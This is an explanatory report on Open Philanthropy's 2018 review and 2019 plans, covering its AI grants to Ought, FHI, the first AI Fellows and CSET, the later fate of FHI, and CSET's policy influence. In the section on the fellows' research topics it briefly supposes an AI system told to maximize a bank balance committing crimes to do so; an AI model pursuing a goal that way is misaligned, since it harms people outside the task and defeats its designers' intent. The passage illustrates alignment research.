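# Open Philanthropy's 2018 review and 2019 plans: the Oxford institute grant, the first AI Fellows and the move into AI policy

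## Open Philanthropy in 2018 and what its annual review reported

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was a San Francisco grantmaker that looked for the causes in which a donated dollar does the most good. In 2018, when it was called the Open Philanthropy Project, it was one of the largest funders of work on risks from advanced artificial intelligence, and it also funded unrelated causes such as prison reform and better housing for hens. It published a review of its own work every year. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2019) compared the staff's work in 2018 with the goals he had published a year before, and set new ones.

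The review dates from when Open Philanthropy was moving into AI policy in earnest. Early in 2019, it committed $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank at Georgetown University. During 2018, it had renewed its support for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford University, and chosen its first AI Fellows, who were PhD students in machine learning.

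### Whose money it was, and how a grant came about

Most of the money belonged to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When CSET opened, the Washington Post article *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (Anderson, 2019) named the couple as Open Philanthropy's primary funders. Because the money was mostly Good Ventures', the grant pages say that Open Philanthropy "recommended" a grant, and Good Ventures usually paid it. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* (Karnofsky) counted 311 grants in 2019, with a median of 13 days between recommendation and payment.

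Each grant had a staff investigator, who was named at the top of the public write-up. Someone else wrote the page, and the investigator and usually the grantee checked it before publication. A fairly small grant from May 2018 is a good example. *Ought — General Support (2018)* explains why Open Philanthropy gave $525,000, enough to hire three or four people, to Ought, a new non-profit led by the former Stanford researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller. Ought wanted to use machine learning to help people deliberate. It planned to break hard thinking into pieces that people and algorithms could share, in a way that kept the combined system true to human interests even as the algorithms took over more of the work. Open Philanthropy thought the research direction was important and neglected. Its technical adviser Paul Christiano was excited about the plan, and the staff trusted his judgement. Stuhlmüller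 seemed ready to change course if something went wrong. There were also "minor indications" that Ought was well run, such as a place in a Stanford start-up accelerator.

That is little documentation by the standards of a government research agency, and much of it rests on Christiano's opinion. He was also putting a grant of his own into Ought, and Open Philanthropy's reference for the research idea was a post he had written. The follow-up also relied on a few people's judgment. Daniel Dewey, the investigator, would call Stuhlmüller once a year, read whatever Ought had published, and lean strongly towards renewal if the research impressed Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers. Other measures of success mattered less. Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1 million over two years in 2019 and about $1.6 million in 2020, but renewals decided this way are weak evidence that the work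 succeeded by anyone else's standard.

### Hits-based giving and transformative AI

Open Philanthropy had a name for its willingness to back long shots. Hits-based giving means accepting that many grants will achieve little, in the hope that a few achieve a great deal. A footnote to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* contains the arithmetic. Take a $1 million grant with a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

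0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. The grant will probably fail, and it may still be an excellent buy. Now suppose that a third of the failures do active harm, at −100 units each. The expected value becomes

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

and the price of a unit doubles to $50,000. So a hits-based funder can put up with a lot of failure so long as the failures are harmless. It has to be much more careful with grants that could backfire.

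Open Philanthropy took its example of a hit from the end of the Cold War. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the Soviet nuclear arsenal, whose report reached the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. They then introduced the law under which the United States helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy conceded that it might never fund anything so valuable in AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how AI is developed and used. It was willing to take that risk because of how large it expected AI's effects to be.

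Open Philanthropy used the term "transformative AI" for software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition is based on impact and doesn't require a particular design, a machine that matches people at everything, or a superintelligence. In principle, even a few narrow systems could qualify, for instance if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and they caused an accidental war. Open Philanthropy thought this scenario very unlikely and offered it only to show how broad the definition is.

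Open Philanthropy said on its AI programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that it was interested in technical research that could make accidents less likely, and in strategic and policy work that could prepare society for major advances.

### The starting point: 2017

In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put the AI programme's 2017 grants at about $40 million, twice what went to either criminal justice reform or farm animal welfare. Of this, $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI, then a young AI laboratory. Three grants for technical safety research, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford, totalled $6.5 million.

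MIRI, a non-profit that works on the theory of how to keep very capable AI systems safe, received the largest of the three grants, $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI is a fair example of hits-based giving, since it made its first, much smaller grant in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda. The Berkeley grant, $1.45 million according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, supported a four-year project on how robots misbehave when their designers specify the wrong objective. That leaves about $1.3 million for Stanford. Excluding OpenAI, the AI programme came to roughly $10 million in 2017.

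### What Karnofsky reported for 2018

In the review, Karnofsky quoted each of the previous year's plans in order and wrote underneath what had come of it. Readers can see at once where the staff fell short, which is more than most foundations offer. But the method is less useful when the goals are vague, as several of these were.

Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy had met its main goal for grants, a total of "well over $100 million" across six areas: AI risk, protection against pandemics and other biological threats, scientific research, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. About $70 million more went to the top charities and incubation grants of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy had finished separating from in 2017. That was down from about $90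 million the year before.

Hiring was Open Philanthropy's other major effort in 2018. Its search for research analysts ran from February to December and ended with five new full-time research staff. Karnofsky said parts of the search were harder than hoped, especially a long trial programme for many candidates at once, which he did not plan to repeat on that scale. Open Philanthropy also hired Beth Jones, the former chief operating officer of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, as director of operations.

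Self-evaluation went less well. Open Philanthropy had planned to review impact and lessons learned internally in each major focus area, and perhaps to publish summaries. Karnofsky reported two such reviews, for criminal justice and farm animals, and no public summaries. The AI team had finished its review in 2017. He saw "hints of impact" only in criminal justice and farm animals. He claimed none for AI, as one would expect of grants that were a year or two old and meant to produce results over decades.

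Open Philanthropy divided its giving into near-termist work, which aims to help people or animals soon, and long-termist work, which aims at civilization's long-run future and includes AI risk. According to the review, it expected to put large sums into long-termist work eventually but found less there that was ready to fund. It therefore planned to hold money in reserve and keep budgets about the same while it examined its assumptions, which made up much of its plan for 2019.

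Karnofsky wrote only one sentence about the AI grants themselves, reporting that the year's largest recommendation in that area was a five-year grant to launch CSET at Georgetown. He did not give the amount. He mentioned neither FHI nor the AI Fellows, and he gave no total for AI, although he had given one for 2017. The format did not require one, since the goal he was reporting against covered all six areas together, but a reader of the review alone could not tell whether spending on AI had gone up or down.

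Even the one grant Karnofsky named was awarded after 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates it to January 2019, and a year later Karnofsky called it the largest AI recommendation of 2019, adding that he had already included it in the 2018 review. He gave no reason. Muehlhauser (2019) had announced the grant on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, and it was by far Open Philanthropy's biggest AI news when the review came out in April, which may be why he included it.

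### The AI grants, one by one

Individual grant records on Open Philanthropy's own pages and in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* fill much of the gap and supply the dates and sums in the table. Three of the awards are classed under global catastrophic risks in general instead of under AI: those described in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* and *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*, and a grant to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The table includes them because Open Philanthropy later listed all three among grants made at least partly for the sake of AI governance. The same list includes a 2018 grant to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which the table omits because Karnofsky counted it as effective altruism. Other small awards may be missing too. The $1,245,000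 figure for the fellowship comes from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*.

| Date | Grantee | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,245,000 | Support for the first AI Fellows, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2018 | Ought | $525,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2018 | MIRI | $150,000 | Retraining programme for AI safety | Good Ventures |
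| June 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | General support, over two years | Good Ventures |
| June 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| July 2018 | FHI | $12,250,810 | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2018 | University of Oxford | $429,770 | Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI | Good Ventures |
| July 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 | AI policy seminars, over two years | Good Ventures |
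| July 2018 | Stanford University | $100,000 | Machine learning security | Good Ventures |
| August 2018 | GoalsRL | $7,500 | Travel and other costs of a research workshop | Good Ventures |
| September 2018 | Center for a New American Security | $400,352 | Richard Danzig's outreach on technological risk | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2018 | UC Berkeley | $1,145,000 | Robust and interpretable machine learning, over three years | Good Ventures |
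| 2018 | Two AI students | about $159,000 | Scholarships, over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2019 | CSET, Georgetown University | $55,000,000 | Launch of the think tank, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| | **Total** | **about $72.2 million** | | |

Several of the smaller research awards supported people who were starting or changing careers. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, MIRI's retraining money was to give programmers who wanted to leave their jobs and move into AI safety three to six months of stipends and guidance. The two scholarships covered tuition, living costs and travel, and Open Philanthropy could only estimate their cost because future fees and exchange rates were uncertain. AI Impacts, a small group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI, received its $100,000 through MIRI, renewing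 support that Open Philanthropy first gave in December 2016. Together with Ought's award, these come to about $934,000, less than 2 per cent of what CSET received.

The university grants went to more conventional machine learning. At Berkeley, Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar used theirs to pay students to work with generative models, which learn to produce data similar to their training data. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*, the aim was to make systems more robust and their decisions easier to interpret. At Stanford, Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr studied how badly a trained model can fail when someone tries to make it fail. Open Philanthropy saw this worst-case testing as a way to find out whether a model is really "doing the right thing".

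CSET accounts for 76 per cent of the table's total. Going by award dates would exclude it, leaving thirteen entries worth $17.2 million, of which FHI has $12.3 million and the other twelve share $4.9 million. The AI programme therefore looked much the same in both years, with one very large grant, first to OpenAI and then to CSET, and other work costing between $5 million and $17 million. The 2018 figure within that range depends almost entirely on how one counts FHI.

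FHI's award was not all for AI, because it also paid for research on biosecurity and on macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-run prospects. Good Ventures listed it under both AI risk and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy later guessed that less than 35 per cent of it had supported AI governance, which would be under $4.3 million. That guess excludes any technical AI research at the institute, so it does not show how much went to AI in total. CSET's share of the total is between 76 per cent, if all of the FHI money is counted, and 92 per cent, if none is.

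## The 2018 money for researchers: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the first AI Fellows

After CSET, the two largest awards of that year were both meant to bring more researchers into the field. One went to FHI, largely to hire and train staff, and the other supported seven PhD students, the first AI Fellows.

### The first AI Fellows

In May 2018 Open Philanthropy chose the seven fellows from more than 180 applicants. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of research. Only the last of these has much to do with risk from AI, and an applicant could meet it without having published on the subject.

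Open Philanthropy gave the fellows a "broad mandate" to think through which kinds of research were most valuable, share ideas, and then act on their conclusions. It also planned to bring them together once or twice a year so they could learn about one another's work and meet other researchers with similar interests.

| Fellow | University in 2018 | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Felix Berkenkamp | ETH Zurich | Robots that learn in the real world without breaking safety limits |
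| Noam Brown | Carnegie Mellon | Strategic reasoning with hidden information, including Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker |
| Ruth Fong | Oxford | What deep neural networks represent internally |
| Jon Gauthier | MIT | Computational models of how people acquire and understand language |
| Michael Janner | Berkeley (incoming) | Flexible, human-like problem-solving in machines |
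| Chris Maddison | Oxford, and DeepMind | Tools for inference and optimization in large models |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Stanford | Provable guarantees that systems stay reliable and fair under attack |

Published estimates of the cost differ. The University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* gives about $1.1 million, Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives $1,135,000, and Open Philanthropy's own page gives $1,245,000. The lowest figure is probably the middle one rounded down, and the highest looks like a later update.

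The highest figure works out at

$1,245,000 ÷ 7 fellows ÷ 5 years ≈ $35,600 per fellow per year.

That is surprisingly little for a fellowship meant to support a student fully. By 2020, each fellow received a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research every year, plus tuition and fees, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). But support ended after the fifth year of the PhD, and some of the first fellows were well into theirs. Raghunathan was in her second year, and Maddison already had a research job at DeepMind. If the terms were similar in 2018, the average fellow's $178,000 would have lasted three and a half years at most.

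### What became of the first fellows

Open Philanthropy later published a list of example research topics for applicants. The list centred on alignment, the problem of making AI systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems become far more capable than the designers. Many topics concerned reward learning, which means teaching a system a goal too complicated to write down. A system told simply to maximize the money in a bank account, for example, might commit crimes to do it. Other topics concerned reliability in situations unlike those a system met in training, including ones designed to fool it, and interpretability, the attempt to inspect a model's workings and see why it made its decisions.

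By that list, Raghunathan and Berkenkamp were working on reliability and Fong on interpretability. Gauthier hoped to specify better objectives for language systems, which is at least close to reward learning. Brown's poker program and Maddison's optimization tools are harder to place, though Open Philanthropy encouraged applications on topics it hadn't listed.

In December 2018 a pseudonymous reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors found some of the fellows' published research interesting but thought most of it had little to do with safety. The few exceptions included a blog post by Gauthier. The awards were then seven months old, and the reviewer added that it was probably too early to tell.

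Four later careers partly support the reviewer's view. Raghunathan's is the best example for the fellowship's supporters. She is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Princeton University, which hosted a talk by her in April 2026, describes her work as turning the scientific study of frontier models' failures into methods that make the models robust and safe. The fellowship probably did not set her on that course. She was already studying reliability under attack when she won it, and her supervisor was Percy Liang, whose laboratory Open Philanthropy had funded the year before. She also had other funding. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* lists a Google PhD fellowship as well. The Open Philanthropy fellowship may have mattered more for introducing her to the funder, which later supported her research group, according to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*, a speaker's biography from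 a machine learning conference.

Berkenkamp also kept to his subject. Bosch's *Felix Berkenkamp*, a staff profile online in 2024, lists him as a research scientist interested in safe exploration, meaning keeping a learning system within its safety limits while it experiments. This engineering problem is fairly different from the fear that AI systems will surpass their designers.

Of the other two, Maddison is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, which listed him as on leave in early 2026. He writes on his home page that he wants to know how the structure of real-world data gives rise to AI capabilities, and to build AI for medicine and biology. Gauthier, whose blog post the reviewer picked out as relevant to safety, is a postdoctoral scholar at the University of California, San Francisco, and uses computational models of language to explain human behaviour and brain activity.

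Two of these four have kept working on making AI systems safe, and both were doing so before Open Philanthropy funded them. A hits-based funder might be content with Raghunathan alone, but learning whether the fellowship changed anyone's path would require comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. The money may not have been decisive for some of them. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a call for applications to a later class, Bergal (2021) welcomed students who already had funding and were drawn by the programme's mission and community.

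### Four more classes, and then none

Open Philanthropy chose a new class every year until 2022.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Estimated cost | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1,300,000 | $260,000 |
| 2022 | not given | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
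| **Total** | | **41** | **$9,010,000** | **$220,000** |

Sources disagree on the 2021 row. Open Philanthropy reported four fellows and $1 million but profiled five people, while Good Ventures gives five fellows and $1.3 million, which fits the profiles better. The cost per fellow in 2022 is probably low because another funder shared it. According to Open Philanthropy, five of that year's eleven fellows also held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, and the two funders split the cost of those five equally.

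The five classes of AI Fellows together cost about a sixth as much as the CSET grant. Between 2018 and 2021, applications more than doubled and the share of applicants who succeeded fell from about 4 per cent to just over 1 per cent.

The fellows' research interests also changed. Seven of the eleven profiles from 2022 mention aligning AI, compared with none of the seven from 2018. The fellows chosen in between had a broad mix of interests. The eight from 2019 included Aidan Gomez, who was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, which is research into making AI more powerful. In 2020 Open Philanthropy chose Dan Hendrycks, who wanted to identify the components of safe AI and measure how well models matched human values. The fellowship may have contributed to the shift towards alignment, but the subject was also growing for other reasons, and by 2022 more students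 wanted to work on it.

In November 2025, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's list of these grants, still ended with the 2022 class. Open Philanthropy seems never to have explained why. Perhaps it thought others were meeting the need, since the Future of Life Institute had been running its own fellowships since 2021. If so, there is a gap again, because the Future of Life Institute is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses its programme.

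### The grant to the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future, and for the first few years he had only three salaried researchers. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by someone who worked there (Sandberg, 2024), dates the turn towards AI to Bostrom's work on a book about existential risks, those that could end humanity or ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI outgrew the book and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI's first backer, the Oxford Martin School, gave it about £2.5 million between 2006 and 2014. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy offered more than five times as much, up to £13,428,434 over three years.

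The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) reports that only £6 million was committed up front and that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy revised the amount five times between November 2018 and January 2021, reaching a final committed total of $12,250,810.

The maximum was worth about $17.6 million at $1.31 to the pound, roughly the rate in July 2018, so Open Philanthropy committed about 70 per cent of what it had offered. The £6 million up front would have been about $7.9 million, so Open Philanthropy added about $4.4 million later. These figures are rough because it presumably converted the money in instalments, and the pound moved a good deal over those years.

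Much of the money was for an education and training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt, which became the Research Scholars Programme and gave young researchers two years at FHI. According to Sandberg, many people wanted to work at FHI, but candidates were often too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's, so FHI decided to train its own researchers. The grant covered the programme's costs until 2021, and up to eight graduate students received full scholarships. Other large portions were for keeping and attracting staff in biosecurity and in the Governance of AI programme. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had set up the governance programme in 2017 and had a separate research grant for it in 2018.

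The reviewer who had read the fellows' papers complained that the published reasoning for the FHI grant was minimal, thinner than the year before, and would be of little use to other donors. The complaint is fair. Open Philanthropy's page has a few short paragraphs on the sums and their purpose, but no assessment of FHI's earlier work, no reservations and no forecast of results. Open Philanthropy gave Ought less than a twentieth as much, yet on that grant's page it at least explained why its staff liked the idea. The nearest thing to a reason for the FHI grant is in Oxford's announcement, where Nick Beckstead, the grant's investigator, credited FHI with major contributions to the study of AI risk and hoped the money would let talented new people enter the field.

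Beckstead knew FHI well. He, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and others wrote a 2014 FHI report on technological risks, which Sandberg cites. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the fellowship grants, had joined FHI in 2012 as one of its first technical AI safety researchers. In such a small field, Open Philanthropy would have struggled to find knowledgeable staff without such ties, and the ties may well have improved its decisions. They are also a good reason for it to publish more than a few paragraphs about the grants.

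The reviewer also doubted that a large grant could do much for FHI, which seemed to be short of suitable people to hire more than of money. This doubt turned out to matter more.

### The freeze and the closure

FHI did hire for a while, and just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, with desks in every available corner. In early 2020 its biosafety team noticed the new coronavirus and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up a forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. The grant was partly meant to keep biosecurity staff at FHI, so this pandemic work is probably its most concrete early result.

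The Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, then stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Sandberg dates the freeze to 2020 and writes that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent, partly because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring. He also describes a small grant that took 308 emails to get into FHI's account within the faculty, even though the funder and the university had already approved it.

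It is unclear how much money sat unused. Sandberg puts the grant at £13.3 million, so the unspent part may be mostly the roughly 30 per cent that Open Philanthropy never committed, or it may include money that Oxford already held. Making some of the grant depend on hiring kept Open Philanthropy from paying for empty posts but did not help to fill them.

Open Philanthropy lists five further grants to FHI totaling about $6.1 million, half the size of the 2018 award. Almost all of this money supported people early in their careers, with about $4.7 million for research scholars and $939,000 for new doctoral positions. Another $400,000 went to administrative and operational support, where Sandberg thought the trouble lay, and $30,000 paid for a survey of economists. The largest of the five grants, $3.1 million, was for research scholars in 2021, after the freeze on fundraising had begun. Either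 the freeze had exceptions or the money reached the scholars by some other route.

It wasn't enough to hold FHI together. Its lead researchers left, and so did most of the promising junior ones. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of those who remained, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His account is consistent with the unspent money, but he was an insider, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The faculty may have had legitimate concerns. FHI had grown from a handful of researchers to about 40 staff, largely on outside money, and a philosophy department's administrators had to process every contract. FHI valued speed and flexibility, which the organization it had joined did not offer.

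The Governance of AI programme, which had become FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Sandberg says has had "great success" since. The 2018 grant wasn't solely responsible for the Centre, because the programme was already a year old when the money arrived and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had helped to start it. But one of the 2018 grant's main purposes was to keep that team together and add to it, and the team has outlasted the institute. Other former FHI staff went on to several new non-profits.

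## AI policy grants and the founding of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In 2018, Open Philanthropy funded only three projects almost entirely for the sake of AI governance. They were Allan Dafoe's research at FHI and two projects at Washington think tanks. Together they received $1.23 million, and a few months later CSET received about 45 times as much.

### Three small grants

Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center, a non-partisan policy forum, $400,000 to hold in-depth AI policy seminars over two years. It hoped the seminars would inform decisions in Washington and "identify and empower influential experts". It renewed the grant with $368,440 in February 2020 and added $496,540 that June. In January 2022 the centre received about $2 million more to train congressional staff and other policymakers, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center*. The Wilson Center (2020) published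 comments from people who had taken its AI lab, a course for congressional staff. One wrote that it had helped their office decide whether to sponsor AI bills. The centre chose these comments itself, but they describe the kind of effect Open Philanthropy was paying for.

Dafoe's £323,646 ($429,770) was for research on the global politics of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had given $299,320 for the same work in 2017, when he was at Yale, to cover two research assistants and the costs of his time in Oxford.

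The third grant, $400,352 to the Center for a New American Security, supported Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had paid $260,000 for him to finish a manuscript on risks from advanced technology, hold a workshop and give about four speeches. The manuscript became *Technology Roulette*, a report for the national security community on managing the risk of losing control of such technology. Open Philanthropy expected him to use the 2018 grant to keep sharing the report's ideas with American officials and to present them to security leaders abroad. One of the report's ideas soon became part of the case for CSET.

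### The people behind the $55 million

The CSET grant, awarded in January 2019, was worth $11 million a year for five years. When Muehlhauser announced it on 28 February, Georgetown University called the new centre the largest in the United States focused on AI and policy. Anderson reported that the centre would start with about 15 staff near the Capitol and grow to 35.

Much of the case for the grant rested on Jason Matheny, the founding director. He had run IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency, and was a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. He also shared Open Philanthropy's interest in doing as much good as possible per dollar. He had worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, which supports research on growing meat from cells. Open Philanthropy thought he combined this outlook with security credentials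 "to a unique degree".

He had recruited people officials would take seriously. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she investigated the first Danzig grant. She then moved to Beijing to study Chinese AI. Open Philanthropy disclosed her earlier job on the grant page. But as with FHI, the funder and the people it funded knew one another well, and outsiders could not fully check the reasons for its confidence in them.

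### The argument for paying for advice

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI research kept progressing quickly, people would more often demand government action. Large funding decisions or new regulations could then greatly change AI's benefits and risks, for better or worse, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore thought it made more sense to have well-informed officials in place when the time came than to push for a particular law immediately.

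Open Philanthropy agreed with *Technology Roulette* that people in national security often confuse technological superiority with security. A country years ahead of its rivals can still suffer an accident with its own systems. Its lead may also start an arms race, or frighten a rival into striking first while it still can. Open Philanthropy counted these dangers among the most important risks from advanced AI, and feared that single-minded pursuit of superiority would make them much worse.

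Finally, good advice was scarce. Matheny said at the launch that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply. Open Philanthropy concluded that his team was the best chance it would have for some time to fill the gap.

The weakest part of this argument is that a security think tank might strengthen officials' fixation on superiority instead of curing it. One of CSET's founding goals was to assess technology in countries of interest to American policymakers, which in practice has often meant China. It called its first spring symposium, in 2025, *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. But officials who come for data on China may also learn about accidents, a subject that probably would not have drawn them on its own.

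### Sign uncertainty

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its AI governance grants, Luke Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. For example, tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth that makes politics more cooperative, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe.

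In his example of a $1 million grant, a 20 per cent chance of harm cut the expected value from 40 units to 20, and a 40 per cent chance would have cut it to zero.

The same numbers show why a funder in this position might pay for research first. Suppose a study could reveal in advance whether the goal would backfire. The funder would then walk away in the harmful 20 per cent of cases, and the expected value would go back up:

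0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 40 units.

The study would be worth 20 units, as much as the original grant. No real study is that reliable, but even a partial answer has some value when the stakes are this high.

Muehlhauser favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, scholarships and career advice for promising people, and training and advice for governments, including the grants to CSET and the Wilson Center. He also funded advocacy for a few goals that Open Philanthropy had come to believe in, such as better methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems are safe to rely on, but he had no concrete list of such goals because his views were still changing. Training congressional staff is less risky than campaigning for a particular rule, which may turn out to be wrong. Training assumes only that better-informed people make better decisions, though advice can do harm too.

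Open Philanthropy made many more AI governance grants after 2018. Muehlhauser counted 14 grants in 2020 that he guessed were more than 90 per cent for AI governance, compared with three in 2018.

### Four risks, checked against events

Open Philanthropy's first worry about CSET was that it might be too early to give useful advice, because the risks and benefits of advanced AI were still speculative. Officials did find uses for CSET's work. By August 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) recalled that it had published its paper on the importance of AI chips a year before shortages put semiconductors on the front pages. Open Philanthropy's worry was better founded for the most advanced AI. In summer 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, a subject it described as still largely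 absent from policy conversations.

Open Philanthropy also feared that drawing attention to AI could bring heavy regulation too soon. It trusted CSET to communicate carefully, and CSET's *Funding Policy* rules out lobbying and advocating for policies. Its researchers still take public positions on policy. In 2025 three of them argued in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that a congressional ban on state AI regulation would stifle innovation and endanger national security. Matheny went further after he left CSET. In 2023, as head of the RAND Corporation, another think tank, he urged Congress to adopt measures including licences for advanced AI, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. But by then ChatGPT had been public for most of a year and senators from both parties were working on AI bills, so CSET is very unlikely to have been the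 main reason for their interest.

Open Philanthropy had written that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. In March 2021, just over two years after the launch, he left for the Biden White House, where he took three posts at once, according to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*. Murdick replaced him, at first as interim director.

That August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years. Its write-up is a single paragraph with no mention of Matheny's departure or of any reassessment, although the staff may have made one privately. CSET announced the new money as $42 million, and neither side explained the difference of about $3 million. Including $8 million that Open Philanthropy had given in January 2021, while Matheny was still in charge, its own figures come to

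$55 million + $8 million + $38.92 million = $101.92 million,

which fits CSET's statement that it had more than $100 million for the years 2019 to 2025. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and the new one was a validation. The renewal does show that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but it had been enthusiastic from the start.

The last risk was that new organizations run into unexpected trouble. CSET seems to have had an easier time than most. It outgrew its planned 35 staff within about two years, and when Toner took over in 2025 she described a team of 50. But it remained heavily dependent on Open Philanthropy, a foreseeable problem for a think tank started by one funder.

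### How much influence CSET has had

CSET's influence is easiest to document through the people who left it for government. The best-known is Matheny, its director, who went to the White House. CSET reported that Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became the Biden administration's senior director for technology and national security. By August 2021, others had gone to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Preparing people for such jobs was one of CSET's founding goals, so it could reasonably count Matheny's move as a success. But it cannot take all the credit for his appointment, because he had already held a senior intelligence post.

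Official reports have also cited CSET's research. In 2021 CSET listed citations by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service, among others. It also listed the National Security Commission on AI, which is weaker evidence because Matheny sat on that commission while he ran CSET.

CSET's experts testify before Congress fairly often. Murdick spoke about AI's long-term risks at a Senate hearing in September 2023. In 2025 Toner testified to a House subcommittee about trade secrets in AI, and Hannas told a Senate committee how China acquires foreign technology. On 22 April 2026 Toner appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee and recommended sharing intelligence about threats and monitoring the misuse of models, according to PulseAugur's *CSET Director Helen Toner Testifies Before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), a machine-written summary.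 This testimony shows that CSET has access to lawmakers, but not that it changed any of their minds.

CSET's strongest claim to have affected policy concerns computer chips. For its September 2025 report *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards to see which Chinese companies were supplying the army. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on the findings, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, then gave the main speech at a CSET conference based partly on the report. CSET wrote that the report had informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports to China, but it named no letter, hearing or bill that resulted.

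The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, after CSET had published its paper on chips and Matheny and Chhabra had taken technology posts in the White House. The timing also makes it plausible that CSET had some influence on the decision, but officials with an interest in China had their own reasons to want controls.

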